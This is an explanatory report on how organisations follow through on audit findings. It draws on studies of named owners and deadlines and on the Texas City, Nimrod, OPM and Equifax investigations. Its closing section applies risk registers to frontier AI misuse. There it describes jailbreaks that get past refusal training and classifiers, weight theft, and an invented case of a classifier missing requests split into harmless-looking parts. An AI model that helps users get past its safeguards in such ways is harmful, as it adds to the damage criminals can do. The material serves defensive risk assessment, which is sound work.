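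One in three government cyber security jobs was vacant or filled by temporary staff in 2023–24, according to the National Audit Office's press release *Cyber threat to UK government is severe and advancing quickly*. Independent assessors examined 58 critical systems in 2024 and found significant gaps. The government's resilience was lower than it had previously estimated, which is a good reason to use independent assessors.

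CLA addressed 18 of its 19 recommendations to VA's Assistant Secretary for Information and Technology, who is also the Chief Information Officer. FedScoop's *VA fails watchdog FISMA audit on IT security, but agency disagrees* reported that the post was vacant and that the Senate had not yet scheduled consideration of the nominee. The Deputy Secretary was covering the post's duties and signed VA's reply. GAO attributed some of VA's problems with managing software to the vacancy.

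CLA found that VA had no "single point of accountability" for controlling access to its systems. At some medical centres and data centres, VA had not clearly defined who owned certain devices on shared networks, and some of the equipment outside the IT office's control had significant vulnerabilities. VA replied that every system has an accountable security officer. CLA's finding and VA's reply could both be true, because VA had assigned only about 95% of its network to particular systems. Many of the unassigned devices were servers that did important or critical work, and an officer responsible for one system may not know that such a server exists.

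### What an implementation rate counts

The simplest way to summarise this follow-up is to count open recommendations. *GAO*, an article on the homeland security news site HSToday, reports that DHS had 459 open recommendations from GAO in March 2025. The total may mean that DHS is slow, or only that it is large and GAO audits it often. An implementation rate, the share of recommendations that an organisation has carried out, is fairer because it adjusts for the number received.

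But an implementation rate gives every recommendation the same weight. Suppose an auditor makes ten recommendations to the owner of site A, the invented site from the discussion of the risk formula. Nine are small improvements that would each cut the expected loss by $10,000 a year, and the tenth is the rebuild, which would cut it by $800,000 a year. If the owner makes only the nine small improvements, the implementation rate is 90%, but the owner gets only about 10% of the possible reduction in expected loss ($90,000 of $890,000 a year). Carrying out only the rebuild would give an implementation rate of 10% and about 90% of the possible reduction.

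The rate also depends on how broadly the auditor words the recommendations. CLA closed 6 of its 23 earlier recommendations to VA in fiscal 2025, a rate of 26%, while VA reported fixing 86% of MITRE's findings by July of the same year. Most of MITRE's findings are faults on particular systems, which can be repaired one at a time. CLA asks VA to do things "consistently" across a huge department, so a recommendation can stay open if a few of the sampled systems still have the problem, and VA's implementation rate can be poor even if it has cut its risk substantially.

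The opposite can happen when an auditor asks only for a document or a procedure. VA could write a good procedure for disabling the accounts of people who leave, get credit for it, and still have former employees who can log in. Auditors also differ in what they accept as proof. GAO closed one of its recommendations to TSA based largely on statements from TSA officials, while CLA wanted to see the evidence for individual closures at VA.

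To assess risk, an auditor has to retest the weakness some time after the fix is marked complete, as the outside tester does with the old password at the pumping station. The share of fixes that still work a year later would be more useful than the share marked complete. It would not measure the whole change in risk, since an attacker who can't get in at one site may try another, but staff could not improve it by moving a date or closing a file.

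## Experiments on scoring, named responsibility and deadlines

An audit can show that VA fixed a weakness, but not whether VA would have fixed it just as soon without an owner or a deadline. Finding out requires comparing fixes that have an owner and a deadline with similar fixes that don't, ideally with owners and deadlines assigned at random. The closest studies are of family doctors, forecasters and software patching, and each tests only part of the practice.

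### Whether people agree on a rating

A finding's priority should not depend on who assessed it. In *Further thoughts on the utility of risk matrices*, Ball and Watt (2013) examined ratings of hazards in public leisure activities, including travel. Assessors gave the same hazard vastly different ratings, and they still differed widely after long reflection and learning. Ball and Watt traced the disagreement to differences in worldview and belief that assessors seldom state.

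Cox had shown that users of a matrix might disagree in this way, and Ball and Watt found that they did. But people may rate a climbing wall differently partly because they disagree about how much danger is acceptable for fun. Engineers rating a pump may agree more often. A company can easily check how often its assessors agree by giving two of them the same ten findings and comparing their ratings.

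Even if assessors agree, a manager may misread the result. Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021), in *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, tested this in two randomised online experiments with 2,699 members of the British public. They used the likelihood levels from the UK's National Risk Register, where each level is about five times as likely as the one below. Moving a flood risk from level 4 to level 3 cuts its likelihood from 5–25% to 1–5%. Moving it from level 2 to level 1 cuts it far less, from 0.2–1% to under 0.2%, but both moves look like one step on a matrix labelled 1 to 5.

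In the first experiment, 1,426 people saw the risks in one of three kinds of matrix or in a short paragraph of text, then answered 18 questions that required comparing risks. Those with a standard matrix averaged 7.60 correct answers and those with text 7.21, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Those with a matrix whose cells grew larger toward the high end averaged 7.75, and their advantage over the text group was barely statistically significant.

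In the second experiment, with 1,273 people, a simpler change had a much larger effect. When the labels ran 1, 5, 25, 125, 625 instead of 1 to 5, the average score rose from 7.61 to 10.39. The standardised effect size was 0.41, which is large by the usual convention, with a 90% confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) of 0.36 to 0.46. The improvement remained when Sutherland and colleagues left out the questions that people could answer by reading the new labels.

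Changing the labels costs almost nothing, so an organisation whose scale rises in this way should probably do it. Even with the better labels, participants got only 58% of the comparisons right. Most were not risk managers, and none had to get anything fixed, so the experiments can't show whether a clearer matrix leads to better repairs.

### A doctor's name on the record

The best evidence on naming an owner comes from the National Health Service (NHS) in England. From April 2014, the NHS required family doctors' practices to give every patient aged 75 or over a named accountable general practitioner (GP), who would take lead responsibility for the services the practice owed that patient. One aim was continuity of care, with patients seeing the same doctor more often.

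The age limit created a natural experiment, which Barker, Lloyd and Steventon (2016) analysed in *Effect of a national requirement to introduce named accountable general practitioners* using regression discontinuity. Patients just over 75 are much like patients just under 75, except that only the older ones qualified for a named doctor. The researchers fitted a trend by age on each side of the limit and measured any jump between the two trends at 75. If continuity of care had jumped there, the policy would have been the likely reason.

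Barker and colleagues had records for 255,469 patients aged 65 to 85 at 200 practices. The share with a named doctor on file jumped from 3.5% to 79.8% at age 75, so the rule certainly changed who had one. They then estimated the effect on patients who got a named doctor because of the rule. They measured continuity as the share of a patient's contacts with the doctor they saw most. A patient who saw the same doctor three times out of five would score 0.6.

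The Department of Health objected that nine months gave the benefits little time to appear, according to Pulse, a magazine for family doctors. In *The impact of a named GP scheme on continuity of care*, Tammes, Payne and colleagues (2019) followed patients for longer, from two years before the policy to two years after. From a random sample of 27,500 patients at 139 practices, they compared those who were 75 or over throughout with those who were under 75 throughout. They used a different index of continuity, which also runs from 0 to 1.

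| Outcome | Study and period | Estimated difference for patients covered by the rule | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuity | Barker and colleagues, nine months | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.02 |
| Contacts with a GP per patient | Barker and colleagues, nine months | −0.11 | −0.31 to 0.09 |
| Change in continuity | Tammes and colleagues, two years | −0.005 | −0.014 to 0.005 |
| Rise in the odds of an emergency hospital admission | Tammes and colleagues, two years | 19% greater | 7% to 33% greater |

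The confidence intervals for continuity are narrow enough that more than a very small improvement is unlikely. Barker and colleagues also found no significant change in referrals, blood pressure tests or a common diabetes test. Cholesterol tests fell slightly at age 75, but they had also fallen at that age in the year before the policy began.

The regression discontinuity study left out patients whom practices had already identified as at particular risk of an emergency admission, because they got a named doctor at any age. These patients may have had the most to gain. The records did not include each patient's named doctor. A comparison at age 75 would also miss any improvement a practice made for all its patients. But Tammes and colleagues found that continuity fell in both age groups after 2014, so a large general improvement is unlikely.

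The extra rise in emergency admissions doesn't show that named doctors did harm, because Tammes and colleagues could not tell whether the policy or something else caused it. Everyone was two years older in the second period, and the chance of an emergency may rise faster for patients in their eighties than for those in their sixties. The comparison is also weaker in the second year because younger patients were entitled to a named doctor from April 2015, although that doctor's role was mostly oversight.

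The policy probably had so little effect because it barely changed how practices worked. Practices had to tell patients the name of their doctor and record that they had done so, but they did not have to change how they booked appointments. The template letter told patients that they didn't need to do anything. Most practices had already assigned each patient to a doctor on their computers, and the named doctor was not necessarily the one the patient usually saw. Telling patients the name also did not enable a part-time doctor with a full list to see more of her own patients.

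The rule set a deadline and required proof only for the notification. Practices had until 30 June 2014 to tell patients who were already 75, and officials could use a code in the medical record to check that they had. Most practices complied. The equivalent in the pumping station example would be for the company to enter Colin Marsh in the register, tell all the operators in writing and give him no time or authority to replace the password. The two studies are good evidence against expecting much from that. They did not test giving an owner control of the money and a milestone for the work itself.

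### What people do when they must answer for a judgement

A named owner may also think differently because she expects to explain herself. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the research on accountability in 1999 and, according to Hall (2015), concluded that it can either reduce or amplify biases. Tetlock later told Government Executive (2017), a magazine for US federal managers, that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement.

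Accountability helps only when people know before they decide that they will have to answer to an audience they respect but whose views they don't know. They must also be free of pressure to justify what they have already said or done.

*Social and cognitive strategies for coping with accountability* (1989), a report of an experiment, sets out the theory behind these conditions. People who know their audience's view tend to move toward it because that takes little effort. If they don't know it, they anticipate objections and think more flexibly. If they have already committed themselves to a position, they put their effort into defending it.

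An assessor who knows that Ruth Pellow wants fewer high risks on her list may therefore rate the shared password as a medium risk. If Marsh has told her that the work is going well, he may look for reasons to keep believing it. Both problems are reasons to have the Head of Internal Audit decide on closure, provided he doesn't reveal his opinion beforehand.

*Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting with staff from several advertising agencies. Accountability could lead them to emphasise what was acceptable to the people they answered to rather than the most accurate information.

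In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to be held accountable for their accuracy, their method, both or neither. Over ten months the forecasters could estimate probabilities for up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a given date. Accountable forecasters were more accurate than the others. Those accountable for accuracy were more accurate than those accountable for method, and the gap grew over time. Accountability for method did more to help forecasters share knowledge that others could use.

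This is relevant to anyone who estimates likelihoods, but the forecasters could learn from their mistakes because each question had an answer within months. Analysts who estimate the chance of rare attacks seldom get such answers, so an organisation mostly has to judge them by their method. But a tester can check Marsh's work in a minute by trying the old password, so it makes sense to hold him to the result.

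### Feedback, targets and action plans

Medicine also has many trials of something close to the audits of federal agencies. In "audit and feedback", somebody measures how closely doctors or nurses follow a standard and then shows them the result. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, has repeatedly pooled the randomised trials. The 2012 edition of its review, *Audit and feedback*, found small but potentially important improvements in practice, and reported that feedback worked better with explicit targets and an action plan.

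The latest edition of *Audit and feedback*, from 2025, is less clear about plans. It covers 292 studies with 678 trial arms (groups that each received one treatment or comparison). In 81% of the studies, physicians received the feedback. The reviewers rated 46% of the studies at low risk of bias and 39% at high risk. They concluded that feedback can improve practice, though by varying amounts, and that other measures delivered alongside feedback can add to its effect.

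The reviewers found no significant extra benefit when those giving and receiving the feedback developed an action plan together. *Audit and feedback* also reports that, contrary to expectations, repeated feedback was associated with smaller effects. Both results come from comparing different trials. Researchers may have repeated the feedback mainly where habits were hard to change, in which case the smaller effects would reflect that difficulty. The result on joint plans does not rule out a benefit from plans that simply tell people what to do, which the reviewers examined separately.

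Trials that randomly assigned people to different kinds of feedback are better evidence. They support comparing people with their peers and making the most important problems easy to find and act on. An unordered register of forty findings would make the most important ones hard to find, even if every finding had an owner.

### Deadlines for software flaws

CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities lists software flaws that attackers are already using and that have a remedy. Since November 2021, federal agencies have had to deal with each flaw by a date given in the catalogue, usually about three weeks after CISA adds it. The list is public, but the deadlines bind only federal agencies.

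In *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog*, Edwards (2024) compared federal agencies with other organisations for Bitsight, a company that sells cyber security ratings. Bitsight scans organisations from outside, over the internet, and its 2023 data covered more than a million organisations and about a fifth of the catalogue. Organisations met CISA's deadline for 40% of the flaws Bitsight detected. Federal agencies fixed 63% more by the deadline than other organisations did, or about 15 percentage points more on average. When critical flaws had a one-week deadline, agencies met it 53.6% of the time and other organisations 34.2%.

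Federal agencies might have fixed flaws somewhat faster than other organisations even without deadlines in the catalogue. In the same data, organisations with more employees fixed flaws faster, and many federal agencies are large. Inspectors general also evaluate agencies every year. But being public bodies is unlikely to explain the agencies' better record on its own, because governments as a whole, including state and local governments that the directive doesn't bind, were among the slowest to fix these flaws.

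The way Bitsight detects flaws can distort the figures as well. In its data, no organisation fixed one flaw in Microsoft Exchange, an email server, on time. But Bitsight could not detect this flaw until September 2023, years after it became public, so organisations that had fixed it promptly never appeared in the data. If agencies and companies had different shares of flaws detected this late, the scanning would account for part of the gap between them.

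Organisations generally fixed flaws with shorter deadlines sooner, but this doesn't show that the deadlines were the cause, because CISA gives the shortest deadlines to urgent flaws. Flaws with one-week deadlines were nearly twice as likely to have featured in ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock up a victim's data for payment. Companies have good reason to fix those quickly whatever the deadline. Similarly, organisations took a median of 174 days to fix flaws in the catalogue and 621 days to fix other flaws, but nearly 60% of the catalogued flaws were critical, compared with 30% of the others. For flaws of medium severity, the time taken was almost the same.

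The directive probably explains some of the federal advantage, but the 15-point gap doesn't measure the effect of a deadline alone. Agencies also got a legal order and a short list of priorities, and the catalogue may have prompted companies to act sooner, which would narrow the gap. Agencies still missed the binding deadline for almost half of the critical flaws they were supposed to fix within a week.

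A better test may now be possible. On 10 June 2026 CISA issued a directive that replaces the old approach with 16 tiers, according to Tenable, which sells software for finding such flaws. Agencies have three days to patch the most dangerous flaws. Researchers could compare repair times before and after the change, both for flaws whose deadlines became much shorter and for those whose deadlines did not. This comparison would come closer to isolating the effect of the deadline, because agencies were under a binding order both before and after the change.

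### How far this carries over to rare disasters

None of these studies measured disasters, and a trial that did would have to be very large. If naming owners and setting dates halved site A's 1% yearly chance of a successful attack, researchers would need to follow about 4,700 such sites with owners and dates, and another 4,700 without, for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 100 sites in each group, they would need about 47 years.

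The evidence can therefore only show whether people do the work, and how well it applies elsewhere depends on the kind of work. Patching is a fair guide to small jobs with a ready-made remedy and a quick test, such as replacing the shared password, but a poor guide to the $10m rebuild of site A, which needs a design, a budget and perhaps two years of construction. A three-week deadline for the rebuild would either be missed or lead to careless work.

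The results from English family doctors are a warning for refineries, where naming someone responsible for a repair could also fail if that person lacks time or authority. The size of the effect does not carry over, because continuity of care depends on many separate appointments and on what patients choose, while a repair is usually one job that somebody can finish. Naming someone might matter more for repairs, but these studies can't show that it does.

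Doctors who receive feedback treat similar patients every week, so an auditor can soon check whether their practice has changed. The operator of a pumping station that nobody has attacked has no attacks to learn from and has to rely on tests and exercises instead.

An agency with a large backlog could run a more relevant experiment on its own plans of action. OMB lets agencies list an office as responsible for a weakness, so an agency could randomly assign half its teams to name a person for every weakness while the rest kept listing an office. A year later, outside testers would check whether each group's weaknesses had been fixed. About 1,000 weaknesses in each group would usually be enough to detect a rise from 40% to 47% in the share fixed, though the agency would need more if some teams were much faster than others. VA's backlog, for example, would be more than large enough.

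## Investigations of accidents and breaches

Disasters such as refinery explosions are too rare to study by experiment, so the evidence linking them to unfinished fixes comes from investigations. Two accidents and two data breaches are especially useful because in each case someone had recorded the danger, or a closely related weakness, before the harm occurred.

A known danger can stay unfixed because nobody owns the fix, because the owner lacks the authority or money to carry it out, because nobody enforces the deadline, or because somebody closes the entry without proof that the danger is gone. Each failure needs its own remedy. For example, naming Colin Marsh as the owner of the shared password would not help if he closed the entry without a test.

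### Texas City, 2005

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City were restarting a unit that makes ingredients for petrol. They pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without letting any out, while a faulty instrument showed the level falling. The liquid overflowed through relief valves into a blowdown drum, a vessel for catching such releases, and shot out of a stack that opened to the air. The vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's investigation report, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). The dead were all contractors in or near temporary trailers, which BP had placed as close as 121 feet to the drum.

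The open stack was a known danger. The drum had eight serious incidents between 1994 and 2004, two of them with fires. Over 15 years, staff repeatedly proposed removing such stacks from the refinery, but BP and the previous owner, Amoco, never did so, mainly because of the cost. In 2002 BP could have connected the unit to a new flare, which burns off releases safely. Managers instead chose a smaller pipe without the connection, saving $150,000.

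An Amoco safety standard, which BP kept, also required the refinery to replace an open stack when it made major modifications to the equipment. The Board found that the refinery should have done this in 1985, 1997 and 2003. BP managers said the 1997 work had only replaced like with like, but the standard made no exception for that. The deadline was tied to major modifications, so it depended on someone recognising them as such.

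The refinery also failed twice to check properly that the unit's relief valves were large enough. A 1993 hazard analysis called for the check. The next year, an engineer read a contractor's study and wrongly concluded that it covered all the pipes leading to the drum. The refinery closed the action on that basis, although the study had left out the pipe from the tower that overflowed in 2005. A 2003 analysis again asked for a review of the valves, with a target date of 31 March 2005, but the refinery never completed it. The explosion came eight days before that date, so the action would not have appeared on a list of overdue work, even though the refinery should have done the review by 1993.

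Many other actions were late. The refinery aimed to close 90% of its process safety actions, which are meant to prevent fires, explosions and chemical releases. It closed 95% in 2002 but only 79% in 2004. The manager responsible for process safety said that the rate had fallen since BP stopped using it to calculate bonuses in 2003. At the end of 2004, the closure rate for actions from incident investigations was 33%. The true rates may have been lower, because the maintenance system did not check that work was complete, and staff could close a job that nobody had done.

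The head of the refinery was formally responsible for its safety, but he depended on BP's head office for money, and BP set targets for 25% budget cuts in both 1999 and 2005. Consultants reported in January 2005 that his strong commitment to safety was "undermined by the lack of resources". This doesn't excuse every local decision, since the head of another BP refinery considered the 1999 cut unsafe and refused to make it in full.

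The Board blamed organisational and safety failings at every level of BP. It also found that a low rate of personal injuries had misled managers about the risk of a major accident. Six days before the explosion, the head of the refinery told supervisors that safety performance in 2005 "may be the best ever".

### Nimrod XV230, 2006

On 2 September 2006, XV230, a Royal Air Force surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave (2017), the lawyer who had led the official review, explained in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that leaking fuel had ignited on an exposed hot pipe.

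The Nimrod had a safety case, a document that uses evidence to argue that an aircraft is safe enough to fly. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team drew it up, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser, according to *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009). The work took almost four years, ending in March 2005, and cost more than £400,000, according to *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books.

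BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards in the safety case "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", according to the review's summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*. One of the hazards, H73, was the kind of fire that destroyed XV230. The hot pipe was unchanged when the project team later rated H73 "Tolerable", a rating the review found had no adequate grounds.

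Three organisations had a formal role, but none checked the work properly. The project team gave the job to a relatively junior person with too little supervision, and QinetiQ did not read BAE's reports before supporting the result. BAE had a schedule for the safety case and rushed to finish it. A deadline for a document can do harm because people can meet it by writing faster without making the aircraft safer.

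Many of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Such a record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. A fleet with a 5% chance of a catastrophic fire each year would still have about a 21% chance of going 30 years without one.

Haddon-Cave also blamed budget cuts and reorganisation at the Ministry of Defence between 2000 and 2005, in a speech published by the UK Judiciary as *“Piper 25” Oil & Gas UK Conference*. The review described a "yawning gap between the appearance and reality of safety", quoted in Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*.

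### The Office of Personnel Management, 2015

The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) holds personnel records for the federal government, including the background investigations used to decide who gets a security clearance. In 2015 it disclosed that intruders had stolen sensitive files. The theft affected 21.5 million people and included 5.6 million fingerprints, according to Tom's Hardware's *House Oversight Committee Blames Former OPM Leadership*.

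OPM kept good records of its security weaknesses in some respects, but it often missed its deadlines for fixing them. The OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Federal Information Security Management Act Audit FY 2014* (2014) found that the offices that owned its computer systems generally set milestones and target dates. The auditors also found adequate proof for all ten closed items they checked, each from a different system. But 38 of OPM's 47 major systems had items more than 120 days overdue. The Chief Information Officer's office replied that it had closed most of these, but its evidence showed only that owners had written corrective action plans for 25 of the 38 systems.

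OPM also let systems run after their authorization to operate had expired. Federal rules required each system to have a full security assessment and a signed authorization, renewed every three years. In fiscal 2014, 21 systems were due for renewal, and OPM failed to renew 11 of them on time. Two of the 11 hosted over 65% of the systems that OPM ran itself, and another two belonged to the office in charge of background investigations.

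The auditors thought a core cause was that missing the date had no consequences. They recommended making compliance part of system owners' performance standards and considering whether to shut down systems without authorization. They also found that the Chief Information Officer's office lacked authority over the other offices, which contributed to poor security testing. But that office itself owned five of the 11 unauthorized systems, so a lack of authority can't be the whole explanation. (The inspector general's own office owned another.)

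Esser (2015), who was responsible for the audits, told Congress that authorizations had been a serious weakness in 2010, had improved enough to drop out of the audit findings in 2012, and had worsened again by 2014.

It is harder to say whether the overdue work caused the breach. The House Oversight Committee's *The OPM Data Breach* (2016), written by the Republican majority's staff, blamed OPM's leaders. According to FedSmith's *New Report Details the Extent of Damage Done by OPM Data Breaches* (2016), it concluded that basic required controls, together with faster use of better security tools, could have delayed, limited or possibly prevented the theft. The House Oversight Committee Democrats' *Cummings Releases Staff Memo on Cyber Attacks Against OPM* (2016) disputed the majority's conclusions and put more weight on weak security requirements for contractors.

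By the majority's own timeline, the intruders took the background files in the summer of 2014, before the inspector general published the audit that November, so acting on it at once would not have protected those files. A much older deadline is more relevant. The Office of Management and Budget had told agencies to require smart cards for logging in to their systems by the start of fiscal 2012, but at the end of fiscal 2014 none of OPM's 47 major applications required one. The intruders used a contractor's stolen login, which smart cards might have made useless.

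### Equifax, 2017

Equifax, a US credit reference company, had a very short deadline for its most urgent patches. In March 2017 the US government warned it about a serious flaw in Apache Struts, widely used website software, for which a patch already existed. According to the House Oversight Committee's 2018 staff report on the breach, Equifax's security team emailed the warning to more than 400 people on 9 March and told anyone responsible for Struts to install the patch within 48 hours.

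Equifax did not patch a known flaw in Apache Struts, software used on the website where consumers disputed errors in their credit records. The company had no complete inventory of its software, so the security team did not know that the site used Struts. A Senate investigation found that the developer who did know was not on the mailing list for alerts about such flaws. Equifax also scanned its network for the flaw, but the scan missed the site. In May 2017 attackers broke in, stayed for 76 days and took personal data on about 148 million people.

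Equifax's policy made the owners of systems and applications responsible for patching, but the House committee found no clear lines of authority in its IT management. Sending the notice to 400 people, like listing "Operations" as the owner of the pumping station's password, made no single person responsible. After the breach, Equifax dismissed a senior manager for failing to forward the notice, although the committee found that nobody had told him to.

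An internal audit at Equifax in 2015 found more than 8,500 known vulnerabilities that had gone unfixed for over 90 days. Senate investigators found that the company never carried out a follow-up audit.

### Sorting the failures

| Case | No owner | Owner without authority or money | Date nobody enforced | Closure without proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas City | Not the main problem | Head of the refinery depended on BP for money | Many late safety actions; three missed occasions to replace the stack | Relief valve action closed by mistake; jobs closed with the work undone |
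| Nimrod | Three organisations had roles, but none checked properly | Junior person ran the project | Schedule covered the document, not the aircraft | Fire hazard rated "Tolerable" without adequate grounds |
| OPM | Not the main problem | Chief Information Officer lacked authority over other offices | Late fixes on 38 of 47 systems; expired authorizations | Not found in the ten items sampled |
| Equifax | Nobody knew who had to patch the website | Less clear | 48-hour limit passed | Scan missed the flaw |

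Equifax was the only case in which the central failure was that nobody had been named as responsible. BP and OPM had people or offices in charge and still left work undone for years. This fits the evidence from English family doctors that naming somebody may change little.

OPM's staff apparently had good evidence for the fixes they completed, but that care did not get the remaining fixes done. A company with this problem needs consequences for missed deadlines. If its problem is more like the Nimrod team's, it needs an outsider to inspect the equipment itself.

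### The organisations that had no accident

All four organisations had a record of the danger or of related weaknesses. The cases were chosen for that reason, so they can't show how often such records lead to disaster. Investigators rarely visit refineries that have equally long lists of late actions but have never exploded.

Overdue work may also be so common that investigators would find it after most accidents anyway. At OPM, 81% of major systems had seriously overdue items. If the same share of all organisations had such items, and the items had no effect on accidents, there would be about a 43% chance that four randomly chosen accidents all happened at organisations with overdue work.

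BP's internal auditors reviewed 35 audits from 2003 and found problems with leadership and accountability in 28 business units. They also reported a maintenance backlog and too little attention to closing safety actions. Most of those units had no disaster on the scale of Texas City's. But by August 2004, Texas City accounted for more than 90% of that year's losses from process safety incidents at BP's refineries. This rough comparison suggests that repeated accidents were probably a better warning than the number of problems found in audits.

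The fatal item is also much easier to identify afterwards. A 2003 BP study listed the top 80 major accident risks at Texas City, and none involved the unit that exploded or the blowdown drums. Even if the refinery had assigned all 80 an owner and a date and finished them on time, the open stack could still have been there in 2005. An earlier safety review had concluded that the tower was not likely to overflow, partly because it had a level instrument and an alarm, both of which failed on the day of the explosion. Better follow-through would not have corrected these mistakes in the assessment.

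Even finishing the relief valve review might not have been enough, because it would probably have produced a recommendation to replace the drum or connect it to a flare. BP would still have had to pay for that work, and its record since 2002 gives little reason to think it would have done so quickly.

### What changed afterwards

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration found 301 violations of the most serious kind at Texas City and fined BP $21 million, the agency's largest fine up to then. BP promised to remove every open blowdown system that handled flammable material from its five US refineries. This remedy is strong because it removes the hazard, so nobody has to remember to manage it. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *BP America (Texas City) Refinery Explosion* lists a recommendation that BP require prompt corrective action after incidents and track whether its refineries close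 the resulting actions.

BP's later record was mixed. In December 2005 operators at its refinery in Whiting, Indiana, overfilled another tower during a restart after a new level instrument failed, and flames shot out of two furnaces. In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration proposed a further $87 million in penalties, mostly because it believed BP had not corrected hazards at Texas City as it had agreed. BP disputed this.

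The evidence on trailers is a little more encouraging. In a digest published 20 years after the Texas City explosion, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board describes a refinery in Superior, Wisconsin, that moved contractors' trailers off the site in the early 2000s and required blast-resistant ones from 2013. An explosion there in 2018 killed nobody. The early moves may have come before Texas City, and we can't tell from one refinery how many lives the changes saved. Still, it makes sense that people are safer away from a blast or behind strong walls.

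After the Nimrod review, the British government accepted almost all of Haddon-Cave's 84 recommendations, many of which were about making responsibility clearer. In 2010 the Ministry of Defence set up the Military Aviation Authority to regulate military flying. The authority introduced duty holders, named officers at three levels of command who answer personally for the safety of their aircraft. An officer who can't reduce a risk far enough with the money and people available must refer it to the next level up.

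This deals with both the lack of an owner and an owner who lacks power, and is stricter than putting a name in a register. But there is little direct evidence of its effect. The RAF retired this version of the Nimrod in 2010, so nobody could compare the same aircraft under the old and new systems. Fatal accidents are also rare enough that a few years without one would prove little.

Equifax agreed in 2019 to pay at least $575 million to settle with US regulators. The settlement requires it to put someone in charge of its security programme, have its board certify compliance every year and get an outside assessment every two years. It had already made its head of security report directly to the chief executive. These changes should make responsibility clearer, but they don't show how quickly Equifax now installs urgent patches.

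OPM has the best public record of what happened next, because auditors return every year. Follow-through was poor at first. The OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit FY 2015* found that most systems still had items more than 120 days overdue. MeriTalk reported that a later audit found such items in 43 of 46 systems. Edwards (2016) reported in *Inspector General*, for the news site Executive Gov, that the number of systems without a valid authorization rose from 11 in 2014 to 18 in 2016.

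OPM then tried to clear the backlog of overdue authorizations by granting them in a "sprint". Auditors found that the assessors did not have enough accurate information to make valid decisions about risk, according to GovCon Wire's *2 Years After Massive Data Breach, OPM Still Has IT Vulnerabilities* (2017).

OPM's security did eventually improve. For fiscal 2024 the inspector general rated it at level 3 of five, "Consistently Implemented", as MeriTalk reported. A year later the OPM Office of the Inspector General (2025) put it back at level 2, "Defined", meaning that an agency has written policies but does not follow them consistently. The scoring also changed that year, so part of the drop may not reflect worse security.

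## Applying the method to frontier AI

The relief valves at Texas City and the website at Equifax had weaknesses that an inspector could have found and tested. Frontier AI, the most capable models at any given time, is harder to assess because each new model may have abilities its developer did not expect. The method still works fairly well for misuse, where a person uses a model to do harm, but much less well for harm that originates in the model itself.

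### The three terms for misuse

The threat is a person or group with the intent to cause harm and the means to attempt it, such as a gang that already breaks into company networks. A student who asks a chatbot how such gangs work is not a threat in this sense.

The two main vulnerabilities are jailbreaks and theft of the model's weights. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and add classifiers, programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers. A user may find a jailbreak, a way of asking that gets past these safeguards. Someone may also steal the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The thief can then run the model on his own computers and remove the safeguards, so a better classifier would not stop him.

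The consequence is the harm the model adds to what the same actor could do without it. If a gang would have caused $8m of damage without the model and causes $10m with it, the added harm is $2m.

"Without the model" can mean without any AI or only without this developer's model, and the difference is large. Suppose three developers sell models that would help the gang equally well. Each can truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would change nothing, because the gang would use one of the other two. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) recommends that anyone who measures added risk should state the baseline. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) for managing catastrophic risks, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, promises to acknowledge significant absolute risks even where its own addition is small.

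### An invented example

A developer expects 200 serious attempts a year to misuse its model for attacks on businesses. An attempt is one gang's whole effort to get help with one attack, however many messages it sends. Each attempt has a 0.02 chance of bypassing the safeguards. If a gang gets through, there is a 0.05 chance that the help makes an attack succeed that would otherwise have failed. Each successful attack costs $10m.

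200 × 0.02 × 0.05 × $10m = $2m a year

On these numbers, gangs bypass the safeguards four times a year and carry out one extra successful attack every five years. Halving the bypass rate to 0.01 would cut the expected loss to $1m a year. The register entry for that fix might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | 1 October 2026. Outside testers got past the safeguards in 20 of 1,000 attempts to get help with an attack. |
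| Threat | Criminal gangs; about 200 serious attempts a year |
| Vulnerability | The classifier misses requests that users split into harmless-looking parts |
| Consequence | $10m for each extra successful attack |
| Level of risk | $2m a year |
| Mitigation | A second classifier that reads whole conversations |
| Expected residual risk | $1m a year; stolen weights have a separate entry |
| Risk owner | Head of Product (at present Joan Trevett), who can delay a release |
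| Action owner | Amir Sadeghi, safeguards engineer |
| Milestone 1 | By 30 October 2026: the jailbreaks from the test no longer work |
| Milestone 2 | By 15 January 2027: the second classifier covers all users |
| Evidence for closure | Outside testers make 1,000 new attempts and no more than 12 succeed |
| Closure decision | Head of Internal Audit |
| Review date | 15 April 2027 |

The closure test needs many attempts because bypasses are rare. If the true rate were still 2%, the fix would pass this test only about 4% of the time, and if the rate had fallen to 1%, the fix would pass about 79% of the time. With only 100 attempts, the testers would see no bypasses 13% of the time even if the rate were still 2%. The testers' success rate is also only a proxy for the gangs' success rate, because the gangs may know tricks that the testers don't.

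The average rate does not show how much loss a single public jailbreak could cause before it is blocked. If a gang posts a working jailbreak online and the developer takes a month to block it, the developer would face about 17 attempts in that time. If they all succeed, they add about $8m of expected loss, four times the original figure for the whole year. The developer therefore also needs a deadline, in days, for blocking any jailbreak that becomes public.

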